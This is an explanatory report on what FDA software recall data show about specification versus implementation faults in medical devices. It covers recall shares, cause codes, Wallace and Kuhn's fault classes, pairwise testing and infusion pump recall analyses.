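# What software medical device recalls show about specification versus implementation failures

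## Software recalls and the two kinds of fault

A software recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a medical device because of a problem in its software. The problem may be a specification fault, in which the manufacturer specified the wrong behavior, or an implementation fault, in which the specification was right but the software does not follow it. Closer study of patients, users and hazards prevents specification faults, while more careful programming and testing prevents implementation faults. Knowing how often each kind occurs and how often each hurts patients would therefore help anyone deciding where to spend effort on device safety, including the makers of devices that learn from data.

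### Devices, recalls and injury reports

American law defines a medical device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or metabolism. The definition covers articles as simple as a tongue depressor. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn's study of recalls from 1983 to 1997, lists insulin pumps, pacemakers, ultrasound scanners and anesthesia machines as examples of devices that contain software. A program can also be a device in its own right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, gives the software that blood banks use as an example. By 2006 more than half of the devices on the American market involved software, according to a count reported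 in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011).

Software does not wear out, and every copy of a program behaves the same way, so a fault in one unit is present in every unit running the same version. The fault may stay hidden for years until an unusual input triggers it.

Under federal regulations in the eCFR, a recall is a firm's correction or removal of a marketed product that the FDA believes violates the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A removal takes the device away from where it is used or sold. A correction addresses the problem without moving the device, through repair, adjustment, new labeling, inspection or patient monitoring. Software corrections are often updates. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, users do not always have to stop using a recalled device or return it, and a recalled implant may stay in the patient. According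 to FDA training slides, routine servicing and enhancements are not recalls, so a software change that counts as an enhancement does not appear in the recall records.

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. When a company learns that its product breaks the rules, it begins a correction or removal and notifies the FDA. The agency can also request a recall, and it can order one if a firm refuses to act on a device that endangers health, though it rarely does so, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*.

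The FDA then ranks the recall by health risk. In a Class I recall, the most serious, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote. In Class III, harm is unlikely. The class is a forecast based on how serious the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and what would follow if it did, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*. A recall can precede any injury, and the 383 software recalls that Wallace and Kuhn collected involved no deaths or serious injuries.

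Each entry in the recall database also has a cause code, a short label such as "software design". The analysis behind the label comes mainly from the manufacturer, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense (Chen, Teng and colleagues, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

Unlike a recall, which concerns a product, an adverse event report concerns a death, a serious injury or a malfunction involving a device. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices must file these reports. Others may file voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that a report does not show that the device caused the harm. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that the frequency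 or cause of an event cannot be determined from these reports alone. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the number of times people used the device is unknown. MAUDE has fields for the device problem and the patient's outcome but none for the stage of development at which a fault arose, so a reader can learn that only if the manufacturer mentions it in the free-text narrative.

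### Requirements, design and code

Engineers develop device software in stages, and a fault can enter at any of them. A requirement states what the device must do, or must never do, in the conditions where people will use it. The specification is the full set of requirements against which engineers build and test the software. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) lists what a typical one covers: inputs and outputs, functions, response times, accepted ranges and limits, what counts as an error and how the software should handle it, and every safety feature. In the design stage, engineers choose a structure and logic to meet those requirements. In implementation, they write code that carries out the design. The FDA and manufacturers also use "specification" more loosely, calling the design document a "software design specification".

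A specification fault is a requirement that is wrong, missing, ambiguous or in conflict with another, so that software obeying it can still be unsafe. A design fault is a wrong choice of structure or logic for meeting a sound requirement. An implementation fault is code that does not do what a sound specification and design call for. Each fault is therefore classified by the earliest stage that went wrong. In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, MIT safety engineer Leveson describes two ways software can be "correct" and still dangerous. It may faithfully carry out a requirement that is unsafe for the system as a whole, or the requirements may omit behavior on which safety depends.

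Two kinds of checking correspond to these stages. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, while validation checks that the device meets the needs of its users and patients, and so that the specification itself is right. The FDA keeps the two terms apart, though many textbooks use them interchangeably, and in its guidance describes software validation as confirmation that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". The regulation behind that guidance changed on February 2, 2026, when the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* brought the international standard ISO 13485 into American rules. As Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) notes, the legal definition of verification now comes from the ISO standards. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

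Verification alone cannot reveal a wrong or missing requirement, because testers compare the software's output with an expected result taken from the specification. If a requirement is wrong, the expected result is wrong in the same way, and the software passes. If a requirement is missing, nobody writes a test for it. Even running every line of code does not reveal the omission, because the missing function has no code.

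The same point holds for mathematical proofs about code. Verification, however thorough, shows that a program satisfies its specification. This means the program meets the needs of patients and users only if any program that satisfies the specification would meet them. A wrong or missing requirement makes that condition false, and evidence that the program matches its specification has no bearing on whether the condition holds.

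In practice, verification can also catch some specification faults. The FDA counts document reviews as verification, and a reviewer may notice two requirements that contradict each other, or a hazard in the risk analysis that no requirement addresses. But a review will miss a condition that appears in none of the documents. Validation can catch it, for instance when clinicians try the device in simulated use, but only if the condition comes up or somebody thinks to test it.

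### An alarm that stays silent

Wallace and Kuhn describe failures in which a device responds wrongly when two events coincide. In one recall, a patient monitor had two cartridge slots. When the cartridge in the second slot detected an artifact (a false signal), the monitor could no longer sound its alarm for readings below the set level. The recall description does not explain how this happened, and three hypothetical histories would each fit it.

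Suppose that each cartridge measures one vital sign, and that the monitor mutes alarms during artifacts to spare the staff false alarms. In the first history, the fault is in the specification, which requires the monitor to sound an alarm when a reading falls below its limit and to mute alarms during an artifact. Nobody considered a true low reading in one slot during an artifact in the other. The programmers follow the second requirement as written, so an artifact in either slot mutes both. Testers hear the alarm when they try a low reading alone and nothing when they try an artifact alone, as specified. Even a tester who combined the two could look up the second requirement and mark the silence as a pass.

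In the second history, the specification covers the coincidence and requires that an artifact in one slot never mute the other. But the designer provides a single artifact flag for the whole monitor, and the programmer codes it as designed. This is a design fault, which a test of the requirement would expose. In the third history, the specification is sound and the design gives each slot its own flag, but the programmer types the wrong slot number, so the first slot's alarm routine reads the second slot's flag. This is an implementation fault, which the same test would expose, as would a colleague comparing the code with the design.

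The three cases look the same at the bedside, and the same update, which makes each alarm depend only on its own slot, may fix all three. An investigator needs the manufacturer's specification, design documents and test records to tell them apart. Wallace and Kuhn had none of these. They classed most such failures as logic faults, based on where the software failed, but acknowledged that some may have begun in the requirements.

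Even with full access to the documents, analysts could disagree about some cases. In the first history, one analyst could argue that the requirement to sound an alarm for a low reading already covered the coincidence, and that the designers violated it. Another could reply that two conflicting requirements are a specification fault whatever the designers did. Some definitions settle the question in advance by placing every fault in the code. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (Feinbube, Tröger and Polze, 2016) defines a software fault this way, as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, but leaves open what makes code correct. Two analysts with different conventions can reach very different totals from the same files.

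### Three different shares

The question of how much of the problem is due to wrong requirements can mean at least three things. The share of faults is the fraction of all device software faults, including those engineers fix before sale, that are specification faults. The share of recalls is the fraction of software recalls that trace back to a specification fault. The share of harm is the fraction of software-related injuries and deaths that trace back to one.

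Specification faults can make up very different shares of all faults, of recalls and of harm, as some made-up numbers show. Imagine 100 faults in a group of devices under development, 20 of them in the specifications and 80 in design or code. Testing before sale removes 70 of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, since testers take their expected results from the specification. That leaves 25 faults in the devices on the market, 15 of them specification faults. If each of the 25 leads to one recall, specification faults cause 60% of recalls, although they were 20% of the original faults. Now suppose the 25 faults injure 12 patients, nine through a single coding error in an infusion pump and three through specification faults. Specification faults then cause 25% of the injuries. Other assumptions would put the three shares in a different order.

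No single kind of evidence covers all three.

| Evidence | Share it can address | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall databases | Recalls, but only for software as a whole | The cause codes include no entry for requirements |
| Expert classification of recall descriptions | Recalls | A short description often fits several origins |
| Investigated accidents | Harm, case by case | Investigators see a small and unrepresentative set of failures |
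| Defect records from other industries | Faults, sometimes including those fixed before release | Products and working methods differ from those for medical devices |
| Adverse event reports | Harm, as a count of reported events | Causes are mostly unverified and the number of uses is unknown |

Recall classes can show whether recalls due to one kind of fault tend to carry a higher assessed risk, but they don't measure actual harm. A device under a Class I recall may injure nobody if the recall reaches every hospital in time.

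### Two opposed expectations

Many safety engineers expect dangerous software failures to begin in the requirements. A column in Communications of the ACM, by an engineer with nearly 40 years in the field, claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Fu makes the milder claim that, in medical devices, the problems behind adverse events often exist before implementation begins. This is plausible because if testing removes many of the faults that depart from the specification, those that reach patients will tend to be ones that conform to it and so pass the tests.

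The opposite expectation is that ordinary errors of logic and calculation dominate. Wallace and Kuhn put about two thirds of the faults they could classify under those two headings and only 4% under requirements, and they advised developers to concentrate on logic and calculation. This expectation is also plausible, because even short programs branch in so many ways that nobody can test every path, and the FDA warns that a seemingly insignificant change to the code can cause serious trouble elsewhere in the program. Many coding errors could therefore survive testing. In a review by Feinbube and colleagues, 58% of 156 papers on the causes of software failure dealt with faults in code, but that figure measures what researchers study and is little evidence of what goes wrong in devices.

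Both expectations could be right, because the column is about accidents, while Wallace and Kuhn studied recalls in which nobody died or suffered serious injury. Fu lists an infusion pump that shut down because of a buffer overflow, a programming error in which software writes past the end of a memory area; the patient received too little of the drug and suffered brain death. One such case disproves a claim about all accidents, but not a claim about most of them. Some of the difference between the two conclusions also comes from how doubtful cases were classified. The column's author traces flawed logic back to inadequate requirements, whereas Wallace and Kuhn classified it as a logic fault unless the description pointed to the requirements.

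## What recall databases count

The FDA's recall records are the largest body of evidence on failures of device software. They show how many recalls the agency and the manufacturers attribute to software, and how serious the FDA judged each one. They show much less about whether the requirements or the code went wrong. Even software's share of all recalls depends heavily on who counted them and what method they used.

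### Software's share of recalls

Published estimates of software's share of American device recalls range from 6%, for 1983 to 1991, to about 15%. The FDA gave a somewhat higher figure than 6% for 1992 to 1998 in its software validation guidance, without explaining how it counted, and Fu cites a still higher one for 1999 to 2005. The later estimates come with more detail about their methods. Kramer, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices*, read the FDA's weekly enforcement reports and sorted the recalls by hand. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, searched recall descriptions for keywords and then reviewed the matches. The FDA, in its *Medical Device Recall Report*, and Chen and colleagues both used cause codes, but Chen and colleagues counted only devices with 510(k) clearance,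 the route to market for a device substantially equivalent to one already sold.

| Period | Software share | Counted by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1991 | 6% (165 of 2,792) | An early count | Recalls |
| 1992–1998 | 7.7% (242 of 3,140) | FDA | Recalls, no method given |
| 1999–2005 | 11.3% | Fu, citing an earlier study | Recalls due to software failure |
| 2006–2011 | 14.7% (778 of 5,294) | Alemzadeh and colleagues | Recall events, by keyword and manual review |
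| January 2009–May 2011 | 15.1% (279 of 1,845) | Kramer and colleagues | Recalls in weekly reports, sorted by hand |
| Fiscal 2008–2012 | 15.1% (746 recalls) | FDA | Recall events, by cause code |
| About 2002–2024 | 9% (3,715 of 43,100) | Chen and colleagues | Database records for 510(k) devices, by cause code |

The rows of the table do not measure the same thing, so they cannot be read as a trend, even though software's share appears to more than double and then fall by over a third. Counting recalls of devices that contain software, for instance, instead of recalls due to software can double or triple the share. For the years in which Fu puts software failures at 11.3% of recalls, Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a study in which software-based devices accounted for 33.4%. Kramer and colleagues found a computer in 605 of their 1,845 recalled devices, but a software problem was the reason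 for recall in only 279 cases.

Recall totals also depend on whether they count events or products. One recall event can cover several products, each with its own database record. The FDA mentions an orthopedic recall that covered 12 sizes of one device. *Class II Recall Analysis*, by FDA recall coordinator Andress (2021), gives 920 recall events but 3,132 recalled products for fiscal 2020. Chen and colleagues' 43,100 recalls must be product records, because two decades at around 900 events a year would yield fewer than 20,000.

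If software recalls tend to list fewer products than other recalls, software will have a smaller share of records than of events. Suppose 15 of 100 recalls are due to software and list 1.5 products each on average, while the other 85 list 2.7 each. Software then accounts for 15% of the events but 9% of the records. These averages are invented, but they show that the drop from 15% to 9% could come entirely from counting records instead of events. The same effect might explain why MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic*, a trade article, puts software at nearly 8% of recalls since 2010, about half the FDA's figure for 2011 and 2012.

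Reporting habits also affect software's share of recalls. Between fiscal 2003 and 2012, the annual number of recalls almost doubled, from 604 to 1,190. The FDA attributes most of the increase to companies that its inspectors had cited for failing to report corrections, and to makers of radiology devices, who reported more after publicity about unnecessary radiation. Radiology devices are common among software recalls, so closer attention to them can raise software's share even if software fails no more often.

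The yearly figures are also erratic. In the FDA's table, software's share of recalls fell from 18.3% in fiscal 2008 to 8.9% in 2010, then rose to 15.8% in 2011, although the accompanying text describes a consistent 15% from 2010 to 2012. The nine-point fall occurred under a single set of codes and is as large as the apparent rise since the 1980s.

Software accounted for about 15% of recalls around 2010, according to three counts that used different methods. This is the best-supported figure, and it is unclear whether the share has risen or fallen since. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 3,934 recall events in fiscal 2020 to 2024: 350 Class I (9%, up from under 5% in fiscal 2012), 3,468 Class II and 116 Class III. *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, from the blog of the vendor MedDeviceGuide, found the cause code "software design"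 on 3,437 of 58,374 records (5.9%) in June 2026. That code accounts for 7.2% in Chen and colleagues' data, but the two percentages are hard to compare because the vendor seems to have included devices that never went through 510(k) clearance.

### What "software design" covers

Chen and colleagues took their records from openFDA, the FDA's public data service. They set AI-enabled devices aside for a separate comparison and sorted the remaining records by cause code. Six of the codes are for software.

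| Cause code | Records | Share of the 3,715 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 3,103 | 84% | A fault in the device's own software |
| Software design change | 157 | 4% | A fault that arose in a revision |
| Software change control | 126 | 3% | Poor control over how the company makes and releases changes |
| Software design (manufacturing process) | 125 | 3% | A fault in software that helps make the device |
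| Software manufacturing or deployment | 111 | 3% | An error in copying, installing or delivering the software |
| Software in the use environment | 93 | 3% | Trouble with other software where people use the device |

The last column is only an interpretation of the labels, because the FDA does not appear to have published definitions. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, calls most of the agency's cause labels self-explanatory, but explains that "PMA", the usual abbreviation for premarket approval, marks a product that had no approval.

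The FDA seems to use "software design" labels to separate software in the device from software on the production line, although the word "design" suggests a contrast with coding. One FDA report lists the labels as "Software Design(Device)" and "Software Design (Process)". The same report uses the heading "Software Design Failures" for a discussion of all software recalls. FDA regulation also uses "design" broadly. The design controls in the FDA's guidance start with documenting requirements and continue through verification and validation.

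None of the six codes is for programming errors or requirements. A missing requirement and a mistyped variable name would most likely both be recorded as "software design", so the 84% is not evidence that most faults begin in either design or code.

A more detailed FDA analysis has the same limitation. Linear accelerators, which deliver radiation therapy, were the most frequently recalled type of device between fiscal 2003 and 2012, with 176 recalls, and software caused most of them. More than two thirds of the software recalls involved compatibility between treatment planning and delivery systems, the user interface or the calculation of doses. These categories identify the function that failed but don't show whether the fault was in the specification or the code, either of which can cause an error in a dose calculation.

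The software codes probably miss some software faults. Chen and colleagues searched the device name, product description, reason for recall and other fields for the word "software" and found 9,639 matching records, 22% of the full set. Only 39% of these had one of the six software codes. Another 1,405 were coded "device design", 1,115 were coded "other" and 608 were under investigation by the manufacturer.

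Some of the "device design" recalls may well be software faults in complex machines. But the search also returns recalls unrelated to software faults, such as those for a defective part in a product whose name includes the word "software". The true share of records is between the two figures, probably closer to 9% than to 22% if most of the extra matches are unrelated to software faults.

In the full set, 26% of records have no usable cause and are listed under "other", "pending", "under investigation" or "undetermined". Some may later get a more specific cause, since the FDA can revise the cause until it formally closes the recall, according to Health Law Advisor. Closing a recall can take years. GAO found that 62% of the recalls begun in fiscal 2020 to 2024 were still ongoing.

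### Faults introduced by later changes

The FDA attributed 192 (79%) of the 242 software recalls from 1992 to 1998 to defects that manufacturers introduced when they changed the software after its first release. In Chen and colleagues' data, the two codes for changes cover 283 of the 3,715 software records, or 8%. Either manufacturers have become much better at changing software safely, or the two figures measure different things.

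The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the recall figures. In fiscal 2008 to 2012, the only code for changes, "software change control", accounted for just 49 of 746 software recalls (7%). If this figure and the earlier 79% both measured the share of faults that came from changes, faults present since the first release would have grown from under 2% of all recalls in 1992 to 1998 (50 of 3,140) to about 14% a decade later. Nothing in the FDA's account of those years suggests such a ninefold increase.

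A simpler explanation is that the FDA assigns each recall only one cause. If a programmer makes an error while writing version 3 of a program, the fault is in the device's software and also arose during a change, but the FDA can record only one of these as the cause. The 79% figure is based on when the fault entered the software, whereas "change control" seems to refer more narrowly to a failure in the company's procedure for managing changes.

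The list of codes has also grown. "Software design change" is missing from the FDA's list for fiscal 2010 to 2012, and MD+DI still counted three software categories for 2010 to 2015. The code appears in Andress's chart of Class I recalls from 2016 to 2018. So the FDA apparently did not have this code for more than half of the period that Chen and colleagues studied.

Some of the gap may reflect real improvement, because the rule that made manufacturers validate software, including every change to existing software, took effect only in June 1997, near the end of the period behind the 79%. Still, differences in how recalls were classified probably account for most of the gap, so the 8% is not a usable estimate of how many faults now come from changes. A better estimate would require checking a sample of "software design" recalls to see whether the first released version already had the fault.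 Even that would not show whether the faults came from requirements or code, since a change can introduce a badly specified feature as easily as a programming error.

### Severity, repairs and harm

Alemzadeh and colleagues used the recall descriptions instead of the codes. They took 13,413 database records from 2006 to 2011 and merged those with the same stated reason, which left 5,294 recall events. From the most frequent words in the descriptions, they compiled a dictionary of 461 computer-related terms, including "battery" and "alarm" as well as "software". Searching for these terms produced 4,200 candidates, which manual review cut to 1,116. They then found 94 more software recalls by searching the product names and the manufacturers' corrective actions for words such as "upgrade". The total was 1,210 computer-related recalls, or 22.9% of all events. Software caused 778 of them, and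 the rest involved hardware, batteries, input and output parts such as sensors and screens, or causes too vague to classify.

Software caused nearly two thirds of the computer-related recalls but only a third of the 42 in Class I, the most serious class. Of the 778 software recalls, the FDA put 14 in Class I, 718 in Class II and 46 in Class III. About 1.8% of software recalls were Class I, compared with 6.5% of the other computer-related recalls.

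The 1,210 recalls covered about 12 million units, and software's share of these units was only 19%, even smaller than its share of recalls. A software recall covered about 3,000 units on average, and a hardware recall nearly 24,000. The kind of device may explain part of this difference. Among the recalls that the researchers considered safety-critical, 15 for radiology image-processing systems covered about 15,000 units, while 15 for infusion pumps covered 945,000. Counting units can understate how many people a software fault affects, because one hospital imaging system may serve thousands of patients.

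Manufacturers dealt with 80% of the software recalls (623 of 778) by issuing a new version or a patch. For another 17%, they issued a notice or instructions, such as a way to work around the problem. Kramer and colleagues similarly found mentions of an upgrade in 82% of a separate set of 523 software recalls from 2002 to 2010.

A fault that new code can fix may have started in the requirements or the hardware. A manufacturer that corrects a wrong requirement must also change the code, which is why a single update could fix the silent alarm in all three of its hypothetical histories. Software can also compensate for faults outside it. Alemzadeh and colleagues found eight hardware-related recalls that manufacturers resolved with a software update. The type of repair mostly reflects what is cheap and practical to change once a device is in use.

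The same team tried to connect recalls with actual harm. They counted 197 of the computer-related recalls as safety-critical, because the FDA had put them in Class I or because the stated reason mentioned a danger to patients or a physical hazard such as overdose, electric shock or fire. They then searched MAUDE for reports of computer-related problems and found 75,267. About half concerned a group of device types with safety-critical recalls, and these reports included 397 deaths and 18,237 injuries.

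Implantable defibrillators and pacemakers accounted for 353 of the 397 reported deaths but only three of the safety-critical recalls, while radiology image-processing systems had 15 such recalls and one reported death. One explanation the researchers offer is that many patients with critical conditions, such as sudden cardiac arrest, depend on the implants. More importantly, the researchers matched reports to types of device, not to particular recalls, and their "computer-related" category includes batteries and circuit boards. The total of 397 is therefore not a count of deaths caused by software, and it does not show which deaths, if any, began with an error in a requirement.

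The FDA can link recalls to harm more directly, because a company that submits a recall also reports the deaths and serious injuries from the defect. For fiscal 2003 to 2012, the agency compared Class I recalls with a matched sample of Class II recalls and found deaths associated with 25% of the Class I recalls and 1% of the Class II recalls. This supports using recall class as a rough guide to danger, though the comparison covers recalls for all causes, not just software.

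### Predicting the cause code from the text

If cause codes followed consistently from the faults manufacturers describe, a program should be able to learn the connection. *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) trained several models to predict both the recall class and the recorded cause. It used 54,165 product records from November 2002 to October 2025 and combined 43 cause codes into nine groups, such as Design, Manufacturing and Labeling. The main model builds on PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. Its inputs are the reason for recall, the product description, and the device's product code, regulation number and medical specialty.

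The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all nine groups. A group's F1 score combines the fraction of its records that the model finds with the fraction of the model's guesses for that group that are right. A perfect model scores 1. When the researchers held back a random fifth of the records for testing, RecallRisk-BERT scored 0.71 on causes, and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.80. When they trained the models on records from before May 2021 and tested them on later ones, the scores fell to 0.28 and 0.18. The best model in that test, a version of PubMedBERT trained on causes alone, scored 0.29.

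One possible reason for the fall is that records from a single recall event often share their wording. A random split can put some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can label a test record correctly because it was trained on a record from the same recall. The mix of recalls also changed over time, and the study does not separate the two effects. The models performed too poorly on later records to be used to fill in missing causes for new recalls. A better model would still learn to reproduce the FDA's labels, including a "software design" label that covers both requirements and code.

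The errors on software records also reflect how the researchers grouped the codes. They put "software design" in the Design group with device design, which left only 0.7% of records in the Software group. Judging by its size, the Software group consists mainly of the codes for change control, deployment and the use environment. RecallRisk-BERT had its lowest F1 score, 0.42, on this group. It misclassified 29 of the 70 Software records in the random test, assigning 15 to Design and 10 to Unknown. Software and Design may both have been reasonable labels for some of the 15, because a fault that arrived with an update can count as "software change control" or "software design", and a short description often gives no basis for choosing between them.

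## What experts found when they classified recalled software faults

The FDA's cause code "software design" covers faults in both requirements and code, but each recall record also contains a short account of the problem, which an expert can use to try to work out where the fault began. Wallace and Kuhn did this for 383 software recalls in a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Of the faults they could classify, they attributed only 4% to requirements. That figure is a minimum, and the true share in their sample could be many times higher.

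### Thirteen classes of fault

For each recall, the FDA data contained only a number, the product's name, and descriptions of the problem and the cause. The researchers could not ask the manufacturers for more. They first reduced each problem to a symptom, such as an alarm that did not sound. In 29% of the recalls a single function went wrong, in 22% the device took a wrong physical action, and in 19% a function produced a wrong output.

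The experts then inferred the type of fault behind each recall. Many manufacturers had not stated it, and in those cases the experts often had to rely on the symptom. They could not determine the type for 41 recalls. They sorted the other 342 into thirteen classes adapted from published lists of software faults.

| Fault class | Share of 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 43% | After a power cut, the device comes back in the "off" state and misinforms the operator |
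| Calculation | 24% | A programmer enters a constant wrongly, or rounding makes a result inaccurate |
| Change impact | 6% | A new version brings back a defect from an earlier one |
| Data | 5% | Invalid input makes the system fail |
| Requirements | 4% | The specification leaves out exceptional conditions |
| Omission | 3% | The released product lacks a vital function or its documentation |
| Quality assurance | 3% | Nobody retests the software after a change |
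| Timing | 3% | Two interacting processes fall out of step |
| Other | 3% | A typing error in an algorithm makes two devices incompatible |
| Initialization | 2% | The program does not store the starting values for its next run |
| Interface | 2% | The software does not communicate properly with an external device |
| Configuration management | 1% | The manufacturer revises the wrong master copy |
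| Fault tolerance | 1% | An operator's mistake triggers an incorrect action |

Many of the failures could have had two or three contributing faults, and the researchers chose the class that fitted best. In 233 of the 342 cases, the description had too little detail to determine which conditions had triggered the failure, and many of these descriptions gave the cause only as "software error".

The classes also overlap, so a small percentage does not always mean a rare problem. "Change impact" accounts for only 6% of the faults, far below the FDA's 79% for later changes, but a fault introduced by an update could fall into almost any class. For example, Wallace and Kuhn classified a manufacturer's incorrect change to a counting routine as a calculation fault, because the error was in the counting.

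Logic and calculation faults dominated fairly steadily over time. In *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, an earlier and fuller report on the same recalls, Wallace and Kuhn (1999) put logic at 30% to 60% of faults in every year from 1985 except 1995, and calculation at about 15% to 30%. The yearly numbers are small, with only 11 logic faults in 1996 and 15 in 1997. A consistent habit of classification would also produce steady shares, so the steadiness is little evidence of where the faults began.

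### Why 4% is a minimum

Some of the devices failed when two or more events reached the limits of their ranges at the same moment. The developers may never have specified what should happen then, the design may have ignored the combination, or a programmer may have coded it wrongly. In their 1999 report, Wallace and Kuhn classified these failures by where the software failed, mostly as logic faults, because the descriptions "usually did not go to the source of the problem". They also acknowledged a "prevalent belief" that most faults are errors in the requirements specification.

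The device that came back "off" after a power cut is also classified as having a logic fault. But a requirement may have specified that behavior as a safe default, without anyone considering what the operator would then see.

The researchers say that logic, calculation and omission faults may all have begun in the requirements. Adding those classes one at a time shows how far the share of specification faults could rise. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

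| What counts as a specification fault | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only faults labeled "requirements" | About 14 of 342 | 4% |
| The above and every omission fault | About 24 of 342 | 7% |
| The above and every calculation fault | About 106 of 342 | 31% |
| The above and every logic fault | About 253 of 342 | 74% |
| The above and all 41 unclassified recalls | About 294 of 383 | 77% |

If none of the 41 unclassified recalls began in the requirements, the low end stays at about 4%, making the full range 4% to 77%. The high end could rise by about two percentage points if it included configuration and fault-tolerance problems, some of which Wallace and Kuhn describe as partly a matter of requirements.

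Neither end of the range is believable. The low end is right only if every doubtful case was a fault of design or code, but the researchers report that many logic faults came from misunderstanding how functions interact under certain conditions, or that they would interact at all. Developers who don't know that two functions interact are unlikely to have written a requirement for it. A manufacturer summarizing a recall in a sentence or two also has little reason to trace the fault back to an early document.

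The high estimate holds only if no logic or calculation fault started in the code. But the researchers' examples of logic faults include errors in pointers, loops and memory management, and their examples of calculation faults include overflow and wrongly coded constants, all of which are ordinary programming mistakes. They list seven typical calculation problems but recommend reviewing the requirements to prevent only one, a graph whose output meant nothing to the user. They do not say how many recalls each example represents, so the list is not enough to produce a better estimate.

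The true figure depends on what fraction of each class began in the requirements. If these fractions are *a* for logic, *b* for calculation and *c* for omission, specification faults make up 4 + 43*a* + 24*b* + 3*c* percent of the 342. With invented fractions of a quarter for logic, a tenth for calculation and a half for omission, the total is about 19%. Specification faults would be the majority only if about two thirds of all the faults in the three classes began in the requirements.

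Missing information about logic faults matters most, because raising *a* by ten percentage points adds 4.3 points to the total, while the same increase adds 2.4 for calculation faults and 0.3 for omission faults. An investigator who obtained the specifications, design documents and test records for 50 randomly chosen logic recalls could estimate *a* to within about 14 points either way at 95% confidence. This would reduce the uncertainty due to logic faults from 43 points to about 12. Many of the files from the 1980s and 1990s have probably disappeared, so a sample of recent recalls would be more practical.

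The same sparse descriptions limit what the study can show about code. The only class that explicitly includes mistakes in translating requirements into code is "other", at 3%, and it also contains hardware and memory problems. Logic and calculation faults account for two thirds of the recalls, but this result describes where the software failed and doesn't establish that bad programming was the cause.

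### Testing pairs of settings

Wallace and Kuhn also asked what a tester would have had to do to make each fault appear. The answer doesn't depend on whether the requirement or the code was wrong. The descriptions had enough detail to answer the question in 109 cases.

Some failures needed only one condition. One device displayed an error message instead of an equipment alert whenever the electrodes were old. Other failures needed two conditions. A ventilator could fail when the altitude setting was 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. In the most complicated case, a pump failed if it had delivered a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock and the battery was charged.

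Of the 109 faults, 106, or 97%, needed at most two conditions. The researchers give the figure as 98% and conclude that testing all pairs of settings could have detected these problems. In this method, called pairwise testing, the tests must include every combination of settings for any two inputs at least once. For example, a hypothetical pump with three inputs, each with two settings, has eight possible combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs.

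| Test | Dosing mode | Extra dose (bolus) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | No | Mains |
| 2 | Standard | Yes | Battery |
| 3 | Body weight | No | Battery |
| 4 | Body weight | Yes | Mains |

One of the recalled pumps stopped updating part of its display when it gave a bolus in body-weight mode. Test 4 would trigger the same fault on the invented pump, whatever the power source.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Wallace and Kuhn give the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each, which has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two inputs and 100 combinations of settings for each choice, so a tester has 19,000 pairs of settings to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs and covers 190 of these pairs, so at least 100 tests are necessary. A published method covers them all in 180.

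A tester who triggers a fault must also recognize that the result is wrong, and the expected result comes from the specification. Anyone can see that a frozen display is wrong. The device with old electrodes is a harder case because it did respond, with an error message. A tester would mark that as a failure only if the specification required an equipment alert. If it required only "a message", every test of that condition would pass.

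The specification also influences which conditions people test. Electrode age and the 31 days on the pump's clock are not device settings, so testers include them only if someone has thought of them as inputs. For a continuous quantity such as flow, testers must also choose which values to try. Testing only flows above 2.2 liters per minute would miss the ventilator fault. Pairwise testing systematically combines the conditions on a list, but a condition missing from the requirements will often be missing from the list too.

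The 97% may not apply to the 233 cases without enough detail. Pairwise tests could have caught anywhere from 31% of the 342 faults, if all 233 needed three or more conditions, to 99%, if none did. The detailed cases may well be the simpler ones, since a manufacturer can more easily describe a failure with one or two triggers. Even so, 106 recalled devices had faults that appeared under quite simple conditions, which suggests that many manufacturers had not tested such conditions or had not recognized the wrong response.

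### Software in infusion pump recalls

Wallace and Kuhn's sample contained no deaths or serious injuries. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) covers 70 recalls of pumps and related products between 2001 and 2017, all in the most serious recall class. Infusion pumps deliver drugs, nutrients or other fluids into the body at a controlled rate. Of the 66 recalls with a described danger to patients, 36 involved too small a dose and 18 too large a dose.

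The researchers assigned each recall to the interaction in which the trouble arose. A fault could lie in the device itself, or between the device and its operator, the patient or the surroundings. They allowed more than one cause per recall and counted 72 in all. The device alone accounted for 64, the operator's interaction with it for six and the patient's for two. Within the device category they counted 45 hardware failures and 17 software failures, plus three cases in which they could not tell which of the two had failed. (These add up to 65, one more than the category's own total.)

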